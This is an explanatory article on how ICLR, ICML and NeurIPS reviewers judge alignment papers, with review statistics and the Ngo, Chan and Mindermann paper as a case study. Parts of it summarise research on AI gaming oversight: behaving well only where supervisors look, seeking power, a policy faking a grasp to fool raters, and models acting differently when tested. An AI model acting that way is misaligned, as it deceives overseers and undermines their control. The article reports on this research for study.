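# How peer reviewers at machine learning conferences have judged alignment papers

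## How a conference decides on a paper, and where alignment papers come from

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each has a main track, which is a yearly general competition for research papers, as well as workshops and special tracks with their own rules. A main-track paper counts roughly as much as a journal article does in other fields.

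Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and how they might fail to. In a simple case, a company trains a language model on ratings from human judges, which rewards answers the judges like. Those answers are mostly, but not always, correct. An alignment paper might propose a better training method, report an experiment in which a model misbehaves, or prove a theorem about an idealised agent. Much of the field's early writing appeared on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, without conference review. When alignment papers are submitted to a conference's main track, reviewers often object that the concern is speculative, the idea is not new, or comparisons are missing. How much an objection matters depends on who makes it and at what stage of the review.

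### From submission to decision

Suppose a group has a method for catching language models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and sends a paper about it to ICML 2026. The deadline is January 28. The call for papers from ICML limits the main text to eight pages, with unlimited references and appendices, and the authors leave their names off because neither side may know who the other is. Safety stands in the list of topics under "trustworthy machine learning", next to fairness, privacy and robustness, so the group will probably file the paper there. (Position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a method, theorem or experiment, go to a separate track.)

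Reviewers look through abstracts and bid on the papers they want to review and feel able to judge. The organisers combine these bids with affinity scores, which estimate how well a submission fits a reviewer's expertise. ICML's FAQ says a reviewer needs the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Each reviewer is expected to handle five or six submissions. With some exemptions, one author of each submission must also serve as a reviewer, so the person who reads the group's paper is quite likely to be another author with several more papers to review. Reviewers don't need any background in alignment. A specialist in robustness or reinforcement learning is a suitable match, but may never have encountered the argument that the group's problem is urgent.

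An area chair, who is more senior than the reviewers, weighs the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. ICML asks area chairs to make sure that each submission has four qualified reviewers and gets at least three good reviews. Reviewers have a month to write a summary, an assessment of strengths and weaknesses, and a few questions for the authors. They also give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The recommendation scale has no neutral point, and ICML asks reviewers to use the two middle scores sparingly.

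On March 24 the authors see the reviews and can write a rebuttal, their reply before the decision. ICML limits this exchange to a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a last follow-up from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. Every reviewer must then write a final justification that states whether the rebuttal addressed the main concerns. The reviewers and area chair also discuss the paper where the authors can't see it. The area chair writes a meta-review explaining the recommendation, and may have to defend or adjust it before a senior area chair. The authors learn the decision on April 30. All this happens on OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use to run their reviewing and publish part or all of the record.

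Area chairs are supposed to do more than average the scores when they write a meta-review. ICML tells them to work from the arguments in the reviews, and its template for a rejection allows up to three major reasons, each supported by arguments. A decisive concern is a criticism that the area chair still treats as a reason for rejection after the rebuttal. It may come from only one of four reviewers, or from the area chair's own reading, while many other complaints in the same reviews don't affect the outcome. The meta-review is therefore the first place to look for why a paper was rejected.

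NeurIPS is piloting a change, described in its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), in which the area chair writes an initial meta-review before the authors reply. The meta-review separates critical concerns from the rest, so authors can focus their reply on the points that could change the decision. A possibly wrong proof or a missing important baseline (an existing or simpler method to compare against) would be critical, but a complaint that the paper is not novel compared with a method the area chair considers largely unrelated would not. Under the NeurIPS main track handbook (2026), authors may report new results in the reply but may not submit a revised paper, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission.

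Some papers leave the process early. Organisers desk reject a submission, or refuse it without judging its merits, when it breaks the rules on format, anonymity or conduct. Recently they have also desk rejected papers over misuse of language models. In 2026, ICLR desk rejected papers confirmed to cite publications that do not exist. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML desk rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers attached to those papers had broken the rules on using language models in their reviews. An outsider therefore cannot assume that a desk-rejected paper was poor research. A great many authors also withdraw their papers.

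### How many papers get through

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. It desk rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 reached a decision, with 5,355 accepted and 8,408 rejected. (These categories add up to 59 more than the total, which the organisers do not explain.) The official acceptance rate of 27.4% divides acceptances by all valid submissions. Among papers that stayed until a decision, the rate was 38.9%. Presumably many authors withdrew after discouraging reviews, but the published counts do not include reasons. Comparing alignment papers with "the acceptance rate" is therefore ambiguous unless the rate is specified.

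ICML has since reported larger numbers for its main track in a fact sheet (ICML, 2026). The most recent NeurIPS totals are for 2025 and come from a NeurIPS fact sheet.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Accepted as share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

Conferences accept about one submission in four across all subjects, so a rejected alignment paper is weak evidence that reviewers dislike alignment. The rate can also be very different within one area chair's batch of papers. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao describes handling 16 papers and recommending one for acceptance, when about four would have matched the overall rate.

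Submissions have grown fast. NeurIPS had 9,467 in 2020, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) names recruiting enough reviewers and area chairs as one of the difficulties that followed. In 2025 the conference used 21,921 reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, or about one area chair for every eleven submissions. ICLR 2026, whose discussion period was cut short by a leak of identities, needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. Reviewer pools that large have to extend well beyond the specialists in any small field, so an alignment author can reasonably assume a reader who is competent but short of time and has no prior stake in the problem.

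### What reviewers are supposed to judge

Under ICML's 2026 instructions, reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). NeurIPS uses nearly the same list, but calls soundness "quality" and presentation "clarity". Alignment researchers more often talk about rigor, motivation and novelty, which match the conferences' criteria fairly closely.

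To judge a paper's rigor, or soundness, reviewers check whether the proofs are correct and start from reasonable assumptions, whether the experiments are well designed, and whether the evidence supports the claims. ICML insists that soundness and impact are separate, so a modest result can be sound, and a paper on an important topic needs evidence as strong as any other paper's. The second point may matter most to alignment researchers, who often write mainly because the stakes are high. If the group's detector works on one model in one artificial setting, the evidence is still narrow, however dangerous undetected misbehaviour may be.

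Motivation falls mostly under significance, where reviewers ask whether the problem is important or relevant and whether others are likely to build on the work. Reviewers can easily see why a faster optimiser matters, but when a paper studies a failure that its authors expect chiefly from more capable systems, reviewers have to accept a forecast, or at least an argument, before they can regard the failure as a problem. Presentation also matters, because a reviewer who cannot find the argument in the paper's eight pages will not look for it elsewhere.

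The written standard for novelty, or originality, is more generous than many authors suppose. ICML states that a paper can be original without an entirely new method, for example by offering new insight from evaluating existing methods, combining known techniques in a well-reasoned way, or removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem. NeurIPS tells reviewers who object to a lack of novelty to supply references and point to the existing mechanism. Busy reviewers may not follow this advice.

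NeurIPS warns area chairs in its handbook that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", which favours mainstream approaches, and reminds them that new approaches cannot at first match the best existing results. For 2026, authors also choose a contribution type, and reviewers adjust their criteria to it. One type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for high-risk ideas with preliminary results, which describes a good deal of alignment work. NeurIPS expects the bar for these papers to be high, so choosing this type does not make acceptance easier.

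These are the rules for 2026. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) announces the next call, with a deadline of January 22 and changes to the reviewing policies. Authors should read it before relying on the 2026 rules.

### Why so much alignment research began on forums

When LessWrong opened in 2009, the people who worried about advanced AI mostly asked about machines that nobody could yet build. They had no systems to experiment on or benchmarks to beat, and an essay on the possible goals of a far more capable agent had no obvious place at a conference on learning algorithms. Many of the writers worked outside universities, for small nonprofits or on their own, and their funders often read the same websites, so a publication record did little for them. Some had never learned to write a machine learning paper, and some thought everyone they needed to reach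 already read their posts. A post can also draw useful comments within a day, while ICML takes three months from submission to decision.

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether it was wise to stay on the forums instead of submitting papers. Defenders mostly argue that dealing with page limits and reviewers takes weeks away from the problem, and that academic incentives favour small questions with quick answers. Critics reply that forum writers repeat work they have never heard of, and that machine learning researchers who open a post often cannot tell what it claims, let alone whether the claim is true. Both sides seem right about some projects. An experiment on an existing language model loses little when it is written up as a paper, and it gains readers who can check it, but a loose conceptual argument about future agents may lose most of its content.

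The division is also less sharp than it was. Alignment researchers can now experiment on language models, and many of them work at universities and AI companies. Some authors write both a conference paper and a companion post that explains the alignment reasoning behind it. But papers still take ideas and vocabulary from research first published as forum posts, and reviewers read those papers without that background.

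### What changes when a post becomes a paper

Readers of a forum post have chosen to read it. Most know the jargon and accept, at least for the sake of discussion, that a capable AI system might pursue the wrong ends. An author can start from that premise, link to older posts for background claims, and write at any length. Conference reviewers are assigned their papers, and everything the decision depends on has to fit in eight pages, or nine at NeurIPS. NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, so they may not see the defense of a premise if it appears only in an appendix.

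A forum post can rest on an argument, a thought experiment or a first result that the author openly calls shaky. Forum readers tend to welcome candour about confidence, and commenters do some of the checking. ICML's call for papers requires every claim to be supported by "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis". Both ICML and NeurIPS tell reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations, but this openness does not make up for a missing experiment.

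Posts and papers differ most in how they treat prior work. A post usually cites other posts, because the earlier discussion took place there. A paper has to explain how it differs from the nearest results in the wider machine learning literature, including results described in other terms by researchers with no interest in alignment. ICML doesn't require authors to discuss work that became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline, but this exception doesn't cover older techniques with unfamiliar names.

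Anonymity complicates submission for authors who have already posted the idea. ICML asks authors to refer to their own earlier work in the third person wherever possible. It allows earlier public versions, but the submission must not point to a version of itself that carries the authors' names. The group with the detector therefore cannot send reviewers to its own post for the full motivation, and has to explain it again in the submission for reviewers unfamiliar with it.

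The reviewers will ask some version of three questions. Why should anyone believe that models behave differently when nobody is testing them, or that it would matter if they did? What does the detector add to existing work on spotting unusual behaviour in neural networks? What evidence shows that the detector works, and could a simpler check have caught the same cases?

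## What the public review record can and cannot show

An author who has seen those three questions in several rejections may conclude that reviewers are harder on alignment papers than on other work. That could mean that conferences accept a smaller share of alignment submissions than of other submissions, which anyone with a complete list of submissions could check. It could also mean that reviewers score an alignment paper lower than an equally good paper on another subject. The second claim is more serious, but it is also much harder to test because the usual measure of a paper's quality is the reviewers' own judgement.

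Conference organisers could test whether reviewers are prejudiced against alignment papers by randomly assigning reviewers to one of two versions of the same paper. The versions would be identical except that one introduction would present the work as alignment and the other as, say, robustness. A difference in scores would then come from the framing. Without such an experiment, a low acceptance rate for alignment papers could reflect prejudice, weaker papers, or authors with little practice in writing for machine learning reviewers. Even counting how many alignment papers were accepted is difficult, because conferences differ in what they release.

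### What the conferences release

Among machine learning conferences, ICLR releases the most of its review record. Under its 2026 author guide, ICLR posts reviews publicly at the start of the discussion period. After decisions, it publishes the author names for every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Authors who withdraw after the deadline cannot delete the paper. ICLR has kept these rules for its 2027 conference. However, reviewers edit their reviews during the discussion, and the new text replaces the old. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) describes an archive that saved dated copies of the 2024 and 2025 reviews for this reason.

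NeurIPS has released less. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that in 2021 it published the reviews of all accepted papers, but those of a rejected paper only if the authors opted in. They mention no release for withdrawn papers. The evidence for ICML is patchier. Yang and colleagues list it among the conferences that do not disclose how reviews changed, and they ask ICML authors to volunteer their scores, but some complete ICML records are on OpenReview. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) used seven from 2025, six for accepted papers and one for a rejected paper.

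An opt-in rule for releasing the reviews of rejected papers can make two fields' acceptance rates look different when they are the same. Suppose two fields each send 1,000 papers to a conference, which accepts 250 (25%) from each. Authors release the reviews of 10% of the rejected papers in the first field and 20% in the second. The public record then contains 250 accepted and 75 rejected papers from the first field, for an apparent acceptance rate of 77%, and 250 accepted and 150 rejected papers from the second, for an apparent rate of 62.5%. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* page carries a notice that its rejection counts cover only papers released by opt-in and may be lower than the real number.

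Reviews of accepted papers contain plenty of objections, but none that prevented acceptance. Someone who reads only these reviews can learn what reviewers ask about alignment work, but very little about what gets it rejected. ICLR is the best of the three sources for learning about rejections.

### What one rejection tells about a paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who happens to review the paper. In 2014 the organisers took about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, recount. In 2021 the organisers repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They made a copy of each selected paper and gave the two copies different reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs, none of whom knew about the duplication. Authors answered each set of reviews separately.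 Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the results:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if both committees decided by lot | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
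| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It would have accepted a smaller share of the rejected papers, mainly because two committees that each reject most submissions will often reject the same ones.

The 14.9% for 2021 counts 118 papers as rejected by both committees, although their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Excluding those papers gives a better estimate for an author who waited for the decision. On average, a committee accepted 26% of the remaining 764 papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it 49% of the time. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 18% of the time. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence against a paper, since it lowers the estimated chance that another committee would accept it only from 26% to 18%.

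These chances apply to the same version of a paper at the same conference, not to a revised resubmission. The 2021 numbers may also slightly overstate the disagreement, since some authors focused on the copy with the better scores. For 50 of the papers, they replied only on that copy.

When NeurIPS showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's discussion, respondents called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of the multiple-choice answers. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or a close piece of prior work that the other had missed. A rejection based on such a specific error deserves more weight than the 18% alone would justify, because the author can check whether the error is real.

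Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the 2014 inconsistency to reviewers' individual opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, an offset for how generous the reviewer is, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once the offset is removed, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two committees' average scores, and the observed correlation was 0.55.

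Cortes and Lawrence call the part of a paper's score that reviewers share objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice the reviewers have in common. If most machine learning reviewers distrusted arguments about future AI systems, both committees would agree in marking an alignment paper down. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent but wrong. The experiments therefore show that chance explains many individual rejections, but they cannot rule out a common bias against a subject. Their published results also do not report on alignment papers separately.

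Chance can also account for a run of rejections. If each submission has a 27% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a group that submits three papers will have all three rejected 39% of the time. With five papers, the figure is still 21%. A few rejections from one group, even a good group, therefore do not establish that reviewers dislike its subject.

### Comparing acceptance rates

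A fair comparison of acceptance rates uses the same denominator for alignment papers as for the whole conference. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of all submissions and 38.9% of the papers that reached a decision. Suppose someone collects 300 alignment papers that reached a decision and finds that ICLR accepted 99 of them, or 33%. That is above the official 27.4%, but the comparable rate is 38.9%, so these alignment papers were accepted at a lower rate than decided papers overall.

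Using decided papers for both groups does not entirely solve the problem, because authors may withdraw more readily in some fields than in others. If two fields each have 1,000 submissions and 274 acceptances, but authors withdraw 200 papers in one and 400 in the other, the acceptance rates among decided papers are 34% and 46%. It is better to base the main comparison on all submissions, including withdrawn ones, and report the rate among decided papers alongside it.

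Both groups should also come from one dataset. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts 19,809 submissions and 5,343 acceptances, an acceptance rate of 27.0% instead of 27.4%. That difference hardly matters for the conference as a whole, but it would add avoidable error to a comparison between fields whose rates differ by only a few points.

Deciding which papers count as alignment is harder, and researchers have to do it before they look at the outcomes. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Adding papers found through citations gave them 2,783 candidates, and they kept 383 after screening. The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers in data. An acceptance rate for "AI safety" in this broad sense might mostly reflect how reviewers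 treat robustness research. The subject areas that authors choose at submission, such as ICML's "trustworthy machine learning", don't separate the fields much better. A careful study would have two people label titles and abstracts without seeing the acceptance decisions, and report how often they agreed.

Such a study also needs a good many papers. Suppose the general acceptance rate is known to be 27%, and a researcher wants to detect a true gap of 5 percentage points. The usual test accepts a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none (significance) and an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists (power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, and the approximate number of papers is:

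n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.05² ≈ 620

The number of papers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 155 papers, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes nearly 3,900. The formula treats the general rate as exact, which is reasonable when the rest of the conference supplies many thousands of papers. If the researcher instead compares alignment papers with another sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,240 papers to detect a difference of 5 points.

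Even a large enough sample would not show why a gap exists. A partial check is to compare alignment papers with other papers that received the same average score. If the alignment papers were accepted less often, that would suggest that area chairs treat them differently. This comparison would not detect harsh scoring, which is the complaint about reviewers.

None of the conference totals, the two NeurIPS experiments or Jin's sample fairly compares alignment papers with other papers, so they neither prove nor refute the claim that reviewers are harder on alignment. ICLR 2027 would be a good opportunity to test it. Submissions closed in September 2026 and decisions are due on December 9, so a researcher could publish a definition of "alignment paper" and the planned analysis before any outcome exists.

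### What 48 safety and alignment papers add

Jin compiled a detailed record of human reviews to test whether AI reviewers notice the problems that matter to human ones. The record is also useful apart from that test. It covers 48 papers from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, chosen from about 2,950 on safety and alignment. Jin extracted 670 concerns from the reviews, and 79 of those concerns were decisive.

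A language model read each paper and its whole OpenReview discussion, beginning with the meta-review. It split the reviewers' comments into single issues and merged those raised by several reviewers. It rated each issue as fatal, major, moderate or minor, based on the reviewers' language before the rebuttal. A separate label recorded whether the area chair afterwards treated the issue as decisive, left it unresolved, considered it resolved, accepted it as a limitation, dismissed it, recast it as a feature of the work, or didn't mention it. An issue that a reviewer called major can therefore be recorded as major even if the area chair accepted the paper.

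A second model run, separate from the extraction, checked the results for contradictions, omissions and invented concerns. A closer audit of 18 papers found the lists for 16 satisfactory in completeness and labelling, and a broader audit of all 48 found no concern without support in the source. Jin also reports 96.9% agreement between two runs of an auditing model, but those runs checked how human concerns were matched to AI-generated ones, and two runs of one model can repeat the same mistake. The audits are fairly good evidence that the 670 concerns are real, but weaker evidence for the exact count, which depends on where one issue ends and the next begins. For one paper, the first extraction listed 16 concerns and a later check merged them into 14.

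Reviewers raised about 14 concerns per paper. By Jin's definition an accepted paper has no decisive concerns, so all 79 belong to the 24 rejected papers, a little over three each. Most concerns did not decide the outcome, which supports the earlier advice to begin with the meta-review. A few of the decisive concerns were about the review process rather than the paper, such as the complaint that reviewers had not taken part in the discussion.

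None of this yields an acceptance rate. Jin chose 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers on purpose, so the 50% in the sample reflects the design:

| Conference | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 8 | 18 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 10 | 5 |
| ICML 2025 | 6 | 1 |

Jin's screening narrows the sample further. Each paper needed at least three substantive reviews, at least two specific technical concerns, and a clear decision with reasons. Jin also excluded papers with poor reviews and picked rejected papers that had serious scientific problems. The sample offers little evidence on whether careless reviewers get alignment papers rejected, because the screening removed many of the cases that would show it.

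Three quarters of the rejected papers come from ICLR, compared with one third of the accepted ones. Jin does not explain this imbalance, although the conferences' release rules are a plausible reason. A difference between the accepted and rejected papers in the sample might therefore be a difference between ICLR and the other two conferences. Only 22 of the 48 papers carry the topic label "alignment", while 41 carry "safety" and 32 "agent" (papers can have several labels). The sample also has no comparison group from another field, such as computer vision, so it cannot show whether reviewers raise any objection more often against alignment work. Even a random sample of 48 papers would reliably reveal only a gap in acceptance rates of about 18 percentage points or more. Jin's record is therefore best read as a collection of well-documented cases.

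### Problems with the ICLR 2026 record

ICLR had the most open review record of any conference, but also the most disrupted year. On November 27, 2025, someone alerted ICLR to a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. People had already used it to collect the details of more than 10,000 papers, and some harassed reviewers or offered bribes. According to reports, people may have known about the bug since November 11, the day authors received their reviews. ICLR froze the discussion, restored the text and scores of all reviews to what they were when the discussion period began, and gave every paper a new area chair.

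The scores displayed in the 2026 record may not be the reviewers' final opinions. In an ordinary year, many scores change during discussion. Yang and colleagues found that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of papers during the ICLR 2025 discussion. In 2026 the reset removed any such changes, though the new area chairs could still read the comments between authors and reviewers. The record may therefore show an unchanged score beside a reviewer's comment that the rebuttal settled a concern. Counting unchanged scores as failed rebuttals would understate the rebuttals' effect.

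The meta-reviews are also unusual. ICLR asked new area chairs, who had not led the discussions, to infer how each would have ended. They had extra time and could consult two colleagues on difficult papers. ICLR reports that acceptance tracked reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years, which suggests that the conference-wide acceptance rate is still usable. The reasons given for a single paper are less certain, since a concern that looks decisive in the meta-review might have disappeared after a few more days of discussion. This uncertainty especially affects Jin's labels for the 18 rejected ICLR papers.

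Reviews written by language models further complicate the record. ICLR allowed reviewers to use these models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It later ran two detectors on all 75,000-plus reviews and emailed the area chairs about those that both marked as entirely machine-written. ICLR acknowledges that such detectors are far from perfect, and it left the area chairs to judge the quality of the reviews. It did not publish the number of flagged reviews, and the public page may not show which ones were flagged.

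If language models wrote reviews at the same rate in every field, acceptance rates could still be compared, with some added noise, but counts of objections would be less reliable. When three reviews of an alignment paper ask for more baselines, one or two of the requests may have come from a language model that generates the same request for most papers. Jin's screening required substantive reviews, but language models can produce those too, so the sample may still include some model-written reviews. Until someone estimates how common such reviews are in each field, the frequency of an objection in the 2026 record is a poor measure of how many people hold it.

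### Why authors' accounts lean towards grievance

Many accounts of how reviewers treat alignment papers come from authors posting on forums or social media. Authors know things that the public record omits, such as unpublished reviews of rejected papers. But they choose whether to write, and a rejection that feels unjust gives them a stronger reason to write than an acceptance or a criticism they agree with.

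A survey that NeurIPS ran in 2021 suggests that feeling is common. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%. Most people whose papers were rejected had presumably expected to get in. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. They may sometimes have been right, given how often two committees disagree. But co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, so authors' judgments aren't a fixed standard either.

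The survey covers all of machine learning and had no question about who complains in public. Still, even if researchers in every field were equally disappointed, alignment researchers' complaints would be more visible than those in fields where people don't habitually discuss their work on forums. Volunteered scores have a similar weakness, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge self-selection in the scores they collect from closed conferences.

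An author's account is good evidence that a reviewer raised an objection, particularly if it quotes the review in full, but poor evidence of how often reviewers raise that objection or whether the area chair cared about it. Readers can compare an account of an ICLR paper's review with the public reviews and meta-review, but when the reviews of a rejected NeurIPS or ICML paper remain private, the author's account may be the only one available.

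## Stating the motivation when reviewers call the concern speculative

The group with the detector has to persuade reviewers that its problem is real and worth solving. If its case depends on systems more capable than any that exist, a reviewer may call the concern speculative. The reviewer might mean that the forecast is wrong, that nobody can check it, or that a conference is the wrong place to argue for it. An author who can't tell which the reviewer means will probably answer the wrong complaint.

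One much-discussed paper is a good test case because it is entirely about a forecast. ICML rejected it in 2023, and ICLR accepted a later version for its 2024 conference.

### From forum report to conference paper

In August 2022 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted a report on the alignment forums for readers who knew machine learning but not alignment. Earlier writers had mostly argued in the abstract that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, might pursue the wrong ends. Ngo retold their arguments as the story of one neural network in training. While the network is weak, it learns both wanted and unwanted goals, because its rewards only roughly match what people want. Later it understands its training and can earn high rewards by behaving well wherever its supervisors look. Once it surpasses people, it pursues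 its goals on a larger scale and seeks power to achieve them.

Forum readers reviewed the report in public. Ngo had written that AGIs would run on networks that process signals orders of magnitude faster than brains. A reader objected that large models tend to be slow, and Ngo agreed that the wording was misleading and changed it. Another reader, who agreed with the report, tried to read it as a sceptical machine learning researcher would and found the sections on large-scale goals the least convincing. This reader also noticed that the case against using some AGIs to supervise others rested entirely on a footnote.

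Ngo, Chan and Mindermann turned the report into a paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), and submitted it to ICML 2023. After ICML rejected it, Ngo complained on Twitter. His complaint is quoted in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a hostile post on SneerClub, a Reddit forum that mocks the community around LessWrong. In the quotation, Ngo says he was told that ICML allows position papers but that the key concerns were too "speculative", which made the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The quoted sentence begins with "[They]", so it doesn't identify who gave this verdict.

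*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a sympathetic essay, reports that the reviewers liked the paper but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". The two accounts are consistent, but the first comes from a critic's quotation, and the essay's is second-hand and gives no source for what the reviewers thought.

The next opportunity came about five months later, when papers for ICLR 2024 were due on September 28, 2023, with reviews scheduled for October. After ICLR accepted the paper, Ngo wrote that, to his knowledge, no major machine learning conference had previously accepted a high-level case for misalignment as an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. He added that an earlier ICML paper on misgeneralised goals had made such a case "a little bit".

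### What changed between the versions

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published the ICLR version under the same title. Readers can compare it with the forum report and a revised preprint from 2023. The preprint describes a test of a GPT-4 model that OpenAI released in March 2023, after ICML's January deadline, so the preprint is later than the text ICML's reviewers judged.

| | Forum report, August 2022 | Revised preprint, 2023 | ICLR paper, 2024 |
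|---|---|---|---|
| When AGI may surpass people | Within the coming decades; cites a survey with a median of 2059 for AI outperforming humans at all tasks | In coming decades | In coming years or decades |
| Opening claim | Without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | Without substantial effort, AGIs "could learn" to pursue goals that conflict with human interests | "Hypothetical AGI systems" "could learn" misaligned goals |
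| Label | A report, in the first person | "Position paper", in the introduction | "Position paper", in the abstract and introduction |
| What counts as a goal | An outcome that the network robustly represents as having high value | A favoured outcome that guides its behaviour through predictions | A favoured outcome, under a definition with three conditions |
| Evidence that models know their own situation | Answers from GPT-3 to a few prompts | A test on which GPT-4 scores 85% | The same test, newer experiments and a caveat about prompting |
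| Loss of human control | Described at length | Mentioned in the abstract | Absent from the abstract |

The authors softened some claims more than others, and a reviewer who objected to the forecast itself would still find most of it in the ICLR version. They changed "millions of copies" of future models to "many copies", and wrote that certain factors "could contribute to" large-scale risks rather than "could lead to" them. But the ICLR introduction still argues that AGIs trained with human feedback "will likely" learn to plan towards misaligned goals and "would likely" seek power in pursuing them. The ICLR version is also bolder about timing than the earlier versions.

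The definition of a goal improved more clearly. In the ICLR paper, a policy (the trained network that chooses actions) plans towards internally represented goals if it meets three conditions:

1. It represents internally some high-level features of its surroundings that it could affect by acting. The authors call these features outcomes.
2. It also represents predictions of what outcome each high-level action, or plan, would bring about.
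3. It regularly relies on both when it acts, and picks the actions it expects to produce certain outcomes that it favours. Those favoured outcomes are its goals.

Researchers can look for each of these conditions inside a network. Ngo and colleagues cite a policy trained to play Capture the Flag, with a neuron that became active when the agent's flag was taken. This is evidence for the first condition but doesn't settle the other two. A sceptic can now accept one part of the claim and dispute another, which was harder when a goal was defined simply as an outcome with high value. Ngo and colleagues say that how much current systems plan this way is an important open question.

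They also added a measurement of situational awareness, their term for a model's ability to identify which of its knowledge concerns itself and its circumstances, and to use that knowledge when choosing actions. In the forum report, Ngo had relied on examples. In one, GPT-3 was asked how to answer a question about the Moon landing if the person scoring the answer is a conspiracy theorist, and it chose the answer that people never landed there. For the later versions, the authors gave GPT-4 an existing set of questions about a model's architecture, training and similar matters, on which earlier tests had been inconclusive. GPT-4 answered 85% correctly without worked examples.

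This shows that the model can supply the knowledge when asked. The argument also requires that a model will use the knowledge to decide how to behave without being asked. In the ICLR version, the authors acknowledge that some of their examples contain prompts that encourage models to reason about themselves, and they call this a step towards models doing so unprompted.

This test improved the paper, but the authors could not have run it for the ICML submission because OpenAI had not released GPT-4 by the deadline. Reviewers may also have become more used to the subject. ChatGPT had been public for only two months at the ICML deadline. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ICLR reviewers had probably seen the argument before they read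 the paper in October.

The venue changed too. The authors describe their contribution as conceptual analysis of existing findings, "as is typical for ICLR position papers", although Ngo reports that ICML also allowed such papers. ICML has since given them a separate track. The decision may also have depended on who handled the paper. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the first had rejected, unchanged. If the essayist's account is right, a more receptive chair might have been enough to get the paper accepted.

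Two decisions are not enough to tell how much each cause contributed. The revisions don't show what reviewers asked for, either. The remark about position papers begins "As a note for this reviewed manuscript", which suggests that the authors had reviewers in mind, but they may have added it before any reviewer saw the paper. Readers can look for ICLR's reasons in the reviews and meta-review on OpenReview.

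### Why a reviewer might be right to object

When a conference accepts a paper, readers can assume that qualified people have checked it. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, people watching through a camera rewarded a policy for grasping a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which only looked like a grasp. Reviewers can check the paper's description of this experiment, but they cannot check the forecast that a much more capable system would knowingly deceive its supervisors, because nobody can run that system. If they accept the forecast because the stakes are high, it is hard to see how they could justify rejecting a different forecast with equally high stakes.

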